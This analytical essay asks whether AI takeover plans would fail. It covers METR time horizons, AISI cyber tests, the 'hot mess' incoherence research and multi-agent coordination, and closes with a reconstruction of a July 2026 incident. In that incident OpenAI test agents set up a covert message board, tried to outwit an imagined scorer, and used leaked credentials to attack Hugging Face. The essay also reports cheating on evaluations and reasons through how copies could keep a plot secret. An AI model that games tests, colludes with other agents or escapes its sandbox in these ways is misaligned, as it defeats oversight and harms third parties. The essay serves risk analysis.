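AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the takeover, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that a later version of the model succeeded in 6 of 10.

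If all 32 steps were equally hard, the first version's success rate per step would be the 32nd root of 0.3, or 96.3%, and the second version's would be 98.4%. A gain of about two percentage points per step would then have doubled the rate of completed attacks. Ten attempts is a small sample, though. If both versions had a 45% chance of finishing, the second would still complete at least three more attacks than the first about 13% of the time.

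These rates include retries. An agent whose first attack on a server fails can usually try another. Suppose each try at a step works half the time. With five tries per step, the agent completes 96.9% of steps and 36% of attacks, and with six, 98.4% of steps and 60% of attacks. So a fairly unreliable model can complete a long attack if failed tries have no consequences. One more try per step can also make about as much difference as the newer version did. AISI found that models kept getting further as it let them read and write more text, up to the limit it had set.

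The steps varied in difficulty. If every step had a 96.3% success rate, the first version would have completed about 18 steps on average, but it completed 22, so its failures tended to come later than the formula predicts. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI's other simulated network, an industrial control system called Cooling Tower, has only seven steps. The later version still finished it in 3 of 10 attempts, which implies a success rate of about 84% per step.

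One hard step can therefore matter more than thirty easy ones, and a better model may suddenly get past it. This may explain how GPT-6 Astra beat Zero Energy, the network that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed to beat.

### Measuring plans in human time

Steps can be counted in a simulated network, but most tasks have no natural list of steps. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, instead measures a task by how long it takes a skilled human. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the method, defines a model's 50% *time horizon* as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

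METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the measurement works. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. The curve is a logistic regression on the logarithm of human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes, which can be written as

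P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)ᵇ).

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, H is the 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the shorter time at which the same curve passes through 80%.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take humans about two hours, though the model may take more or less time. Its chance of success on a particular two-hour task can also be far from 50%. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take humans between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retries could help with the mixed third, but the model had already failed six times in a row at each task in the hardest third.

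Horizons have grown fast. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the longest horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) estimated a doubling time since 2024 of 89 days after adding new tasks, compared with 109 days on the old ones. AISI calculated a doubling time of about four months from METR's 80% horizons. It had estimated 4.7 months for its own cybersecurity tasks, but Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded that trend.

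The latest horizon estimates are much less certain than the trend. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, and quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it". METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview, and warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzes the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

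Cheating makes the measurement harder still. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same software. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate of the horizon depends on what it does with such runs:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
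| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR considers none of these measurements robust, and thinks Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models. Counting every trick as a failure may be too strict when judging whether an AI could carry out a dangerous plan, because a misaligned AI would have no reason to follow METR's test rules. But many of the tricks exploit flaws specific to a test environment, so they would not work elsewhere.

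In November 2026, METR updated its tests to include much longer and more open-ended tasks (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

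### Extending the curve to a month of work

A takeover might take months, so it matters how success falls on tasks much longer than the horizon. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple answer. If an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human time, its success halves with every additional H:

P(t) = 2^(−t/H).

This is the same formula for compounding errors, with minutes in place of steps. Ord found that it fitted METR's early data reasonably well, and suggested that longer tasks involve more subtasks, any one of which can cause the whole task to fail.

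Mythos Preview provides a rough test of the half-life model, which predicts an 80% horizon of about 5.2 hours if the 50% horizon is 16 hours. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives the actual 80% horizon as 4 hours. Mythos Preview therefore fails more often on short tasks than a constant half-life would predict from its 50% horizon.

Ord has since changed his mind for much the same reason. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a more flexible curve known as the Weibull:

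P(t) = 2^(−(t/H)ᵏ).

When k is 1, this is the half-life model. When k is below 1, the risk of failure per minute falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model he examined, and usually close to 0.6.

There are at least two possible explanations. An agent that is still on track after ten hours may have understood the task and built something sound, so it is less likely to fail in the next hour than it was in the first. Alternatively, the tasks may vary in difficulty. If an agent always succeeds at half of them and always fails at the other half, the tasks still going well after ten hours are more likely to be from the half it always completes. On this second explanation, getting far into a plan suggests that the plan was easy, but no individual plan becomes less likely to fail as the agent carries it out.

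The table compares three curves for Mythos Preview. All three assume a 50% horizon of exactly 16 hours, and the Weibull and logistic curves also pass through 80% at 4 hours.

| Human time | Half-life | Weibull | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 96% | 93% | 94% |
| 4 hours | 84% | 80% | 80% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40 hours | 18% | 23% | 29% |
| 160 hours | 0.1% | 1.1% | 9.1% |

The curves give similar success rates over the range METR can measure, but at 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, the highest rate is more than ninety times the lowest. If the 80% horizon were 3.1 hours instead of 4, the logistic curve would give about 12% at 160 hours and the Weibull about 3%, while the half-life figure would stay the same.

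The existing data don't show which curve is right. Hamilton found that the logistic curve fits slightly better than the Weibull, while Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before considering the data. The curves differ greatly for very short tasks. The 99% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds 99% of the time, is only a twentieth as long under the Weibull as under the logistic curve, so it is unclear how long a task can be before a model becomes too unreliable for work that must not fail.

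Figures from real work also count against the half-life model. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a human two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. With a constant half-life, doubling the length squares the success rate, which would give 21% for the longer tasks. But researchers choose which tasks to give the agents, and they may delegate a long task only when it looks unusually suitable. Success would then seem to fall more slowly with task length than it really does. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that such choices may also explain part of its agents' improvement since March.

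The choice of curve affects how many warnings people should expect. If reckless AIs kept attempting a 160-hour plan, the half-life model implies about 1,000 failures for each success, too many for anyone to overlook. The logistic curve implies ten, which people might put down to an unusually bad year.

However, both figures are extrapolated from a lower bound. If Mythos Preview's horizon is 32 hours, the half-life model gives 3.1% at 160 hours, about thirty times its earlier figure. If horizons start at 16 hours and double every four months, as METR's data roughly suggest, they reach 128 hours after a year. If each curve also keeps its shape, all three then put success on the 160-hour plan between 42% and 44%. The choice of curve therefore matters much more for how many failures would come first than for when a month-long plan would become feasible.

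Nobody knows if that pace will hold. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimates that capability scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR attributes most of the acceleration as of October 2026 to AI. Naam notes that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. If they are right, the pace depends on how long companies can keep raising their spending.

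### Checking the work along the way

People constantly make mistakes on long projects but still complete them, because they notice and fix many of the mistakes. An AI could do the same. Suppose it splits the 160-hour plan into ten pieces of 16 hours, each with a 50% chance of success. If it tries each piece only once, the whole plan succeeds 0.1% of the time, which is much worse than the logistic curve's estimate for the undivided plan. But if it can tell perfectly whether each piece worked, and can try each one up to seven times, the plan succeeds 92% of the time.

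Splitting a plan therefore helps only if the AI can check the pieces. Suppose the AI has an even chance of getting a piece right on each try, mistakes a failed piece for a good one with probability m, and keeps trying until a piece passes its check. A piece that passes is then good with probability 1/(1 + m). All ten pieces are good 39% of the time if m is 10%, but less than 2% of the time if m is 50%, however many tries the AI has.

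Hacking often gives clear feedback, since an attacker can usually tell whether it has got into a server. In AISI's narrower cybersecurity tests, Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks on every attempt. Each would take an expert at least eight hours. AISI says these tasks are too short to show how quickly reliability would fall on longer ones, but the results suggest that a model can be far more reliable than the general curve implies when it can see what went wrong.

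Research gives much poorer feedback. In METR's November update, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America explains that reinforcement learning has improved coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers, but is harder to apply to tasks like choosing a research direction, where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. METR's result doesn't show whether the models could tell that their evaluations were poor. If they couldn't, more tries would not have helped much.

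An agent can mistake noise for progress even when its task has a numerical score. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an experiment in which METR gave six models up to $10,000 per run to speed up the training of a small language model that volunteers had already greatly improved. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but careful checks showed that their gains were random noise. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 achieved real speedups of about 1% and 1.5%. METR estimates that people spend around $2,500 for each 1%, so the better agents were still some way from competing with humans on larger budgets.

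Everyday work at AI companies is also harder than METR's tests. Naam estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He corrected the OpenAI figure for vague or impossible requests. He concludes that benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do. Part of the gap exists because METR times people who are new to a task, and an expert on the project might finish it up to ten times faster. The rest of the gap is probably real. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* reports that work OpenAI's agents appear to have finished can contain mistakes that take humans a lot of effort to correct.

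A takeover would include tasks with both fast and slow feedback. An AI could quickly find out whether it had copied itself to another computer, but might not know for months whether an official had believed its story. So undetected errors are most likely to build up in the parts that involve people.

### Opponents who react

METR's tests also leave out anyone who wants the model to fail. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin thinks the graph reveals almost nothing about whether AI will pose existential risks. He quotes METR's own list of how its tasks differ from real ones. The tasks involve no competing agents, few scarce resources and very few severe penalties for mistakes. METR thought that competing with other agents would probably make tasks harder.

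The Last Ones had no active defenders, and models were not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. Retries are much less useful when a failed one can end the attack. Without defenders, an agent with an even chance of success on each try at a step, and unlimited tries, would always complete the 32 steps eventually. If each failed try had a 5% chance of alerting someone who stops the attack, the agent would complete them only 21% of the time. Defenders who also change passwords and close off routes would lower its chances on later tries.

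In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that METR's best-known graph requires only 50% success and so doesn't measure reliability. A thief who can attack a thousand companies will do very well with a 50% success rate, but an AI that gets only one attempt at a takeover needs a much higher one. Present error rates are therefore a stronger reason to expect takeover attempts to fail than to expect thefts to fail.

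An AI can also choose plans that suit its abilities. It could look for a short route, wait for humans to give it access it would otherwise have to steal, or leave the difficult parts to people who think they are helping with something else. Each of these reduces the number of steps it must complete without a mistake. METR chose the tasks used to fit its curve, so the curve can't measure how much easier a plan becomes when the AI picks it.

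Waiting is itself a long plan. If an AI has a 1 in 10,000 chance of revealing its aims in each task, it has only a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 tasks without a slip, and a popular model does far more tasks than that every day. Goertzel's argument about the web of lies is strongest here. But an AI that is doing its job well may not need to lie, so its chance of slipping could be far below 1 in 10,000. To serve as a warning, a slip also has to look different from the ordinary mistakes all models make, or the people who see it will probably just correct the work.

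## Whether the failures of capable models are scattered or purposeful

Nearly all the failures we see in capable models may be ordinary mistakes. In 2023, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a machine learning researcher then at Google Brain, proposed the *hot mess theory*, which holds that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. He called an agent coherent if its actions serve one consistent set of goals. Humans are apparently the smartest creatures on the planet, yet we want things that conflict, change our minds and sabotage our own plans. He thought people who fear misaligned AI usually assume that a very smart machine would pursue one goal more consistently than any person or institution ever has.

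If Sohl-Dickstein is right, a misaligned AI is more likely to cause something like an industrial accident than a coup, and people should see the problem coming. A coherent AI with slightly wrong goals might make a treacherous turn, but he wrote that incoherence "will be obvious at every stage of development". His view resembles Goertzel's sordid stumble, except that Sohl-Dickstein doubts the AI would have a steady aim to hide.

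### Ranking sixty entities

To test the theory, Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 scientists he knew, most of whom had worked in both neuroscience and machine learning. Four of them chose 60 entities, including machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions. Five people ranked the whole list by intelligence and six ranked it by coherence. One person did two of these jobs, but nobody ranked both qualities, and he didn't tell them his hypothesis. He asked the coherence group how well each entity's behavior fits the pursuit of a single fixed goal, and how far the entity is from being "a hot mess of self-undermining behavior".

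One group ranked the entities by intelligence and the other ranked them by coherence. Among living creatures, institutions and models alike, the entities ranked as smarter tended to be ranked as less coherent. The models were also ranked as far less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence. He concluded that building very capable AI is unlikely to lead to superhuman pursuit of a misaligned goal, though he called the survey a pilot and its results suggestive.

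The raters agreed fairly well about intelligence but differed greatly about coherence, so they may not have been answering the same question. Sohl-Dickstein suggested that crows might be as coherent as sea anemones and only look less so because we understand fewer of their actions. In the Alignment Forum discussion of *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, one reader thought that people were calling things coherent when a simple description fit them, which would explain why a thermostat was rated so coherent. The same reader pointed out that an institution can become well known by being clever or by being well organized, while one that is neither never makes the list. Among the listed institutions, the two qualities will therefore tend to look opposed even if they are unrelated in general.

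So the survey is weak evidence about AI, but it raised a question that researchers could study by experiment. Three years later Sohl-Dickstein, by then at Anthropic, helped run such experiments.

### Splitting errors in two

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same tasks many times and split their errors into a part that stays the same from run to run and a part that varies:

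Error = Bias² + Variance

Incoherence = Variance / Error

Incoherence ranges from 0, when a model goes wrong in the same way every time, to 1, when its errors are random and don't tend toward any particular wrong result. It describes the mix of errors, regardless of how many there are.

The measure has a simple meaning for programming tasks, where each attempt either passes or fails a test. Suppose a model passes a certain test in a fraction p of its runs. Its error on that test is 1 − p. By the formulas in the paper, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p), so its incoherence on that test is

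p(1 − p) / (1 − p) = p.

If we pick a failure at random from many equally weighted tests, incoherence is therefore the chance that a new run would pass the same test. It is zero if the model fails the same tests every time.

The following figures are invented to illustrate how the measure can rise as a model improves.

| | Weaker model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Total error | 40% | 10% |
| Incoherence | 0.25 | 0.6 |
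| Random error | 10 points | 6 points |
| Systematic error | 30 points | 4 points |

The better model makes both kinds of error less often. Its incoherence is higher only because its systematic error fell more (87%) than its random error (40%). But people give better models more to do. If the weaker model handled 1,000 tasks and the better one handles 10,000, the number of systematic errors rises from 300 to 400.

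### What the experiments found

*The Hot Mess of AI* tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models, all of which are now well behind the best systems. The tasks included graduate-level science questions from the GPQA benchmark, 5,700 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broader exam, and 500 real programming problems from SWE-bench Verified. They also included questions about how a model would behave in situations that matter for safety, such as whether it would resist being disconnected. The models tried each task 30 times. On the programming problems, they had up to 250 messages or an hour per attempt.

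The most robust result is that errors become more incoherent as models reason longer or take more actions. This held for every model and kind of task. Difficulty could have explained it, since models think longer about hard questions, so the team also split the attempts at each question into those that used more reasoning than the median and those that used less. The two groups were about equally accurate on the science questions, but the longer attempts were much more incoherent.

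On a single programming test, incoherence equals the pass rate, so failing more often lowers it. Incoherence rises overall only if more of the failures happen on tests that the model can sometimes pass. The main result therefore shows something about how models fail on long tasks that isn't obvious in advance, though some readers thought it was trivial because models make more mistakes on harder tasks.

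The results for model size are much less clear. The team sorted the MMLU questions into groups by how long one large Qwen3 model reasoned about them. As the Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became less incoherent on the easy groups and more incoherent on the hardest one. On the hardest questions, larger models made fewer errors of both kinds, but the random kind fell more slowly. The errors of Google's Gemma 3 models also became more incoherent with size on the hardest questions, but those of Meta's Llama 3 models didn't. Reasoning length predicted incoherence better than size did.

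Telling a model to reason for longer improved its accuracy and made its errors slightly less incoherent, except for Sonnet 4. This effect was much smaller than the difference between naturally long and short attempts, where the long ones were more incoherent. Both results can hold because the instruction applies to every attempt, whereas a model that reasons for a long time without being told to may have got lost.

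When asked a safety question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between the two possible answers on almost every attempt. The team picked this example because it was among the most variable, so it isn't typical. Still, anyone who asked the question only once would have got an unreliable answer about the model's wish to survive, with no sign that it was unreliable.

### A small model that tries to reach a goal

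Exam questions are a weak test of how models pursue goals, so Hägele and colleagues also built a toy version of the problem. They wrote an algorithm that walks downhill toward the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface in four dimensions. The bowl curves 50 times as sharply in one direction as in another, which makes it harder to descend. They trained small language models to copy the algorithm, writing out each step digit by digit. The models had between 47,000 and 5 million parameters (adjustable numbers) and learned from about 18,000 walks of 4,096 steps each. Each trained model then walked on its own for 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points.

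The lowest point represents the right goal. A model with high bias misses that point on average, while the endpoints of a model with high variance are widely scattered. Both bias and variance fell as models got larger, but bias fell much faster. The team concluded that the models learned the correct objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps. If the same were true of powerful AI, we would expect it to have roughly the right goal and sometimes fail to achieve it, which is much better than reliably pursuing the wrong one.

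I would not put much weight on that "if".

The models always chose the most likely next digit, so a second walk from the same starting point would have ended in the same place. The variance must therefore come from differences between starting points. A model that always stopped one unit short of the lowest point, whichever side it came from, would make the same mistake every time. But its stopping points would surround the target and average out to it, so the measured bias would be zero. A critical LessWrong post, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, adds that the small models had high bias because they lacked skill. They had no rival goal, so their improvement is weak evidence about whether a skilled model would have one.

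### Rare betrayals look random

In the same post, the critic objected to the measure itself. By this definition, a broken model that gives the same answer to every question is perfectly coherent, while a model with a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million is extremely incoherent, even though it is hardly ever wrong. The critic saw no reason to conclude that the second model wouldn't pursue goals of its own.

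The problem is worse for an AI that chooses when to misbehave. Suppose the accounting agent pays 99% of its bills correctly and sends the other 1% to the same hidden account. If we treat each payment as a test, the formula above gives the agent an incoherence of 0.99. An honest agent that mistypes the account number on 1% of its bills gets the same score. One of the researchers replied to the critics that a deceptive schemer would show up as bias, because it consistently brings about a particular unwanted outcome. That is true of a schemer that acts in most runs, but one that rarely acts looks like noise, and one that is still waiting to act adds no errors to measure.

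The incidents of 2026 show that the score is a poor measure of purpose. GPT-6 Astra carried out supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of AISI's runs, which by the same formula gives an incoherence of about 0.71. Claude Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of Anthropic's simulated runs, which gives 0.18. But Astra was patient in its attacks, so a model can be methodical in doing something even when it is hard to predict whether it will do it.

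One of the researchers accepted part of this criticism in a reply quoted with *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. The researcher said that a more precise name for what the team had measured would be "cross-sample error-consistency". The team had not studied how many errors a model makes, or whether the errors within a single run go together. The researcher also agreed that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for alignment, especially for superintelligence. The team then changed "incoherence" to "error-incoherence" in the paper and revised the accompanying blog post.

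### Do the results support the conclusion?

The measure's results could have other explanations. One critic suggested that a short line of reasoning can make only one or two of the answers to a question look plausible, while a long one can be made to support almost any of them. Longer attempts would then give more varied answers because of the question, whatever the model was like. Comparing long and short attempts at the same question doesn't rule this out.

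The team also assumed that the answer key is correct for every question. Where the key is wrong, a model that reliably gives the true answer counts as biased. Wrong keys would probably account for a larger share of the errors on easy questions, because models make few real mistakes there, and this would make those errors look more systematic than they are.

The LessWrong post accuses the paper of emphasizing its results on model size selectively. The paper's abstract stresses that larger models are more incoherent "in several settings", but in most experiments incoherence stayed about the same or fell as models grew. For Gemma 3, it fell in four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly in the hardest. The revised blog post by Hägele and colleagues describes the relationship as inconsistent and claims only that making models larger does not reliably make their errors more coherent,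 which the evidence supports.

The paper's theoretical argument is weaker. It treats a language model as a dynamical system, meaning something that moves from one state to the next by a fixed rule, and says that almost no dynamical systems optimize a fixed goal. The critic answered with a rebuttal written by Claude Opus 4.5, which pointed out that almost no dynamical systems produce grammatical English either. Developers get grammatical English because they train for it. One of the researchers replied that this was the paper's point, since developers have to work for every property they want. But the argument then depends on which properties developers are trying to produce.

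### Whether developers train for coherence anyway

Companies want AI agents that can finish long jobs, and much of the progress in time horizons consists of getting better at finishing them. In the discussion of *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, one participant proposed multiplying intelligence by coherence and calling the result general competence. If the usual arguments about AI risk are restated in terms of general competence instead of intelligence, the hot mess objection no longer applies to them. An AI with little coherence would struggle to take over the world, but it would also struggle to compete with more coherent AIs for customers, and perhaps even to do well in training.

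Sohl-Dickstein had already suggested multiplying ability by coherence in a similar way, and saw that this could weaken his argument. If one system has an ability of 100 and applies half of it coherently, its effective ability is 50. If its successor has an ability of 1,000 and applies only a fifth of it coherently, its effective ability is 200, four times as high despite the successor being much less coherent.

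One of the researchers replied that companies are trying to reduce their models' total error and aren't specifically trying to change the mix of random and systematic errors. This is a fair defense of the measurements, but it doesn't make the hot mess theory more reassuring. A model whose few remaining errors are all random could still finish most of its long plans, including harmful ones.

A takeover also doesn't seem to require extraordinary coherence. Another participant thought that "human levels of coherence will do fine for that". In *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a reader named Jakub imagines giving unlimited power to the US Congress, which the survey ranked among the least coherent institutions. He expects it would still gather resources and protect its position. People have built empires despite quarreling, hesitating and contradicting themselves, so it is hard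 to see why an AI would need to be more coherent than they were.

### What either kind of failure would tell people

If capable models mostly fail in scattered ways, people should expect accidents. Hägele and colleagues imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down. Such a disaster would alarm everyone, but people would learn from it that AI is unreliable, and the natural remedy would be to make it more reliable.

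That remedy could leave the more dangerous errors in place. When the team averaged up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to each question, random error fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while systematic error stayed the same. For the better model in the illustration, averaging 32 answers would cut random error from 6 points to about 0.2 and leave the 4 points of systematic error untouched. Total error would fall by more than half, but about 96% of what remained would be systematic. If some of that came from an unwanted aim, averaging would make the system pursue that aim more consistently. The team notes that averaging is often impractical for real-world actions because they can't be undone, but an AI could still draft a plan many times before acting on it.

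Systematic failures are easier to study, provided they show up in tests. When the accounting agent sends money to a made-up supplier, its developer can rerun it from the same point 30 times. If the money goes to the same account in 25 of the runs, the agent probably has some stable reason for sending it there. If the runs produce a duplicate payment, a wrong date and 28 correct transfers, the first theft looks more like an accident. But if the agent steals on only 1% of such occasions, 30 reruns have a 74% chance of showing no theft, and the developer might wrongly conclude that the first theft was a fluke.

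The researchers expect one kind of purposeful failure to persist. Systematic error can arise because a model hasn't fully learned what its developers rewarded, or because they rewarded the wrong thing. Better models should learn the reward more fully and make fewer random errors, so where the reward is badly chosen, that choice would cause most of the remaining error. The researchers therefore think their results make reward hacking relatively more important. Their expectation also fits Christiano's description of models that cheat for high scores.

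Current failures are hard to classify as either accidental or purposeful. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, places them between unintentional harm and persistent harmful goals. A model may blackmail or sabotage as a means to some other objective, but nobody has shown that models can develop a stable aim of undermining human control. Scattered failures today are some evidence that current models lack such an aim. They are much weaker evidence about later models, which may be trained differently and have more reason to hide it.

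Sohl-Dickstein proposed that researchers should worry more about the frightening kind of misalignment if they find that coherence has started to rise with intelligence. This would be a useful warning because nothing has to go wrong first. Jakub objects that an extremely clever and coherent system could pretend to be less coherent. It would have to make convincing mistakes across thousands of tests, and Goertzel would presumably doubt that an early system could keep that up.

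Even AIs that really are hot messes might not be safe. According to *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Sohl-Dickstein has said he finds it worryingly plausible that people could lose control of a whole collection of them.

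## Whether many AI agents can act together

A plan that is too long for one AI might be manageable for several hundred working in parallel. But each additional participant could also give the plan away, by making a careless mistake, by refusing to help, or by telling a human. Suppose a plot needs 700 agents, and each independently has a 1% chance of exposing it. The chance that it stays secret is

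0.99⁷⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0009,

or 0.09%. Even if each agent had only a 0.1% chance of exposing the plot, it would stay secret just half the time. This is a good reason to expect large AI conspiracies to fail early, as long as the agents really do decide independently.

### When the agents are copies

In a 2020 post on how similar AI systems are likely to be, Hubinger pointed out that training an advanced model costs far more than running it, so its developer will probably run many copies. Most other organizations would find it cheaper to pay for that model than to train a rival, and those that did train one would tend to imitate a method that had already worked. He therefore expected the AI systems in use at any time to be about equally aligned or misaligned. If they were misaligned, he expected either all of them to turn against humans at once or none to, and he thought a joint betrayal would be less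 likely to fail.

In the extreme case, 700 copies always make the same choice, so they count as one agent. There is a 99% chance that none of them exposes the plot and a 1% chance that all 700 do. The average number that expose it is still seven, as it was for independent agents, but when agents are independent, at least one almost always exposes it.

Copies of a model share its tendencies, but they can still act differently because a language model chooses its words partly at random. If a model reports wrongdoing in 1% of its runs, about seven of 700 copies in similar situations will report it. Copies are much better at keeping a secret if the 1% mostly reflects our uncertainty about what kind of model it is, because then they will tend to all report or all stay silent.

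| Where the 1% comes from | Chance that 700 agents keep the secret |
|---|---|
| Each agent has its own independent 1% chance of exposing the plot | 0.09% |
| There is a 10% chance that the model is a type whose copies each expose the plot 10% of the time, and otherwise none ever do | 90% |
| All the copies make the same choice | 99% |

Someone who knew only that a single agent has a 1% chance of exposing the plot could not tell which row applied.

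### Copies with interests of their own

Shah thought that Hubinger's argument proved too much, because humans are built very much alike yet constantly fail to coordinate or strike bargains. Even identical systems can conflict if they have *indexical* preferences, which are preferences about oneself. For example, if two copies each want to be the one in charge, they can't both get what they want.

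Shah also expected developers to fine-tune their models on different data for different jobs, which could give them different aims. Hubinger replied that once a system is general enough, fine-tuning mostly determines which task it does and leaves its underlying aims unchanged. He thought copies of a model would cooperate even if their preferences were indexical, meaning that each copy wanted things for itself.

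Shah and Hubinger also disagreed about how much similarity between AIs would help them avoid detection. Shah listed five ways people could get a warning of deception, and thought similarity would make only one, exposure by another AI, less likely. The AIs could still be too clumsy to hide their deception, or a human could demonstrate it convincingly. Hubinger thought similarity would make bungled attempts less likely too.

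### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI unintentionally gave a large number of similar agents a chance to work together. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what the agents did from their messages and from about 1,300 transcripts of their actions and reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research. OpenAI let the three researchers work on its premises for six days. It could redact non-public information from their report, but they say that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

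OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a hacking test. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and bring back a "flag", data that proves it got in. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks are unintentionally impossible to complete this way. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access. About 95% of the agents that took part in the attack were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and about 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

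Agents had been finding ways to communicate for two months. According to OpenAI, an agent in a training run in May needed a file it could not access. It reasoned that another agent might have it, so it left a note in a shared internal store of software packages, asking for the file. Other agents found notes like this and began to leave their own.

In early July, agents used the store so heavily that it crashed. OpenAI investigated and moved to a fresh copy of the store, which erased the messages. None of the agents had reported the others, but their combined traffic attracted attention. This gives some support to the argument from poor coordination, since a larger group is harder to hide even if every member is loyal.

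OpenAI restarted its tests on July 7, and within a day agents were communicating through the new store. They may have had practice, since OpenAI says it had trained the research model while the earlier message board existed.

The board that the attackers used began on the evening of July 8, when an agent with an impossible task posted a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. One agent that found the board wrote in its reasoning, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". By July 13, about 1,200 agents had taken part and sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

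Within hours of the first message, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, and could have passed by submitting it. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded from it that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the flag in the wrong way. They spent the next few days trying to outwit this scorer, although OpenAI had not set up any such check.

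Some of the agents thought Hugging Face might store records of other test runs that would show how the scorer worked. On July 10, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials somebody had left exposed on the internet and posted them on the board. Early the next morning, it found a way to read files on the company's servers. The share of agents on the board taking part in the attack then rose from about 20% to more than 90%, and about 700 joined in all. OpenAI reports that agents ran their own code on 41 of the systems Hugging Face uses to process datasets, and downloaded four of its private code repositories.

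The attack slowed early on July 12, when a large fraction of the agents stopped running at the same moment. The investigators don't know why, but they suspect something outside the agents' control shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13, six days before OpenAI detected suspicious activity.

### Why the agents joined

Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several of the following reasons:

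| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To get information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| To gain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| To explore opportunistically | 44 |
| Another agent assigned it, or it was taking a share of the work | 25 |
| To reset the software it was supposed to break into | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

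The investigators did not have time to check the classifications in detail. When they asked for each agent's main reason, about 60% of the agents wanted to understand the scorer and about 30% wanted solutions or other agents' records. Many agents were confident that their task had no solution, so they were probably not looking for an answer to copy.

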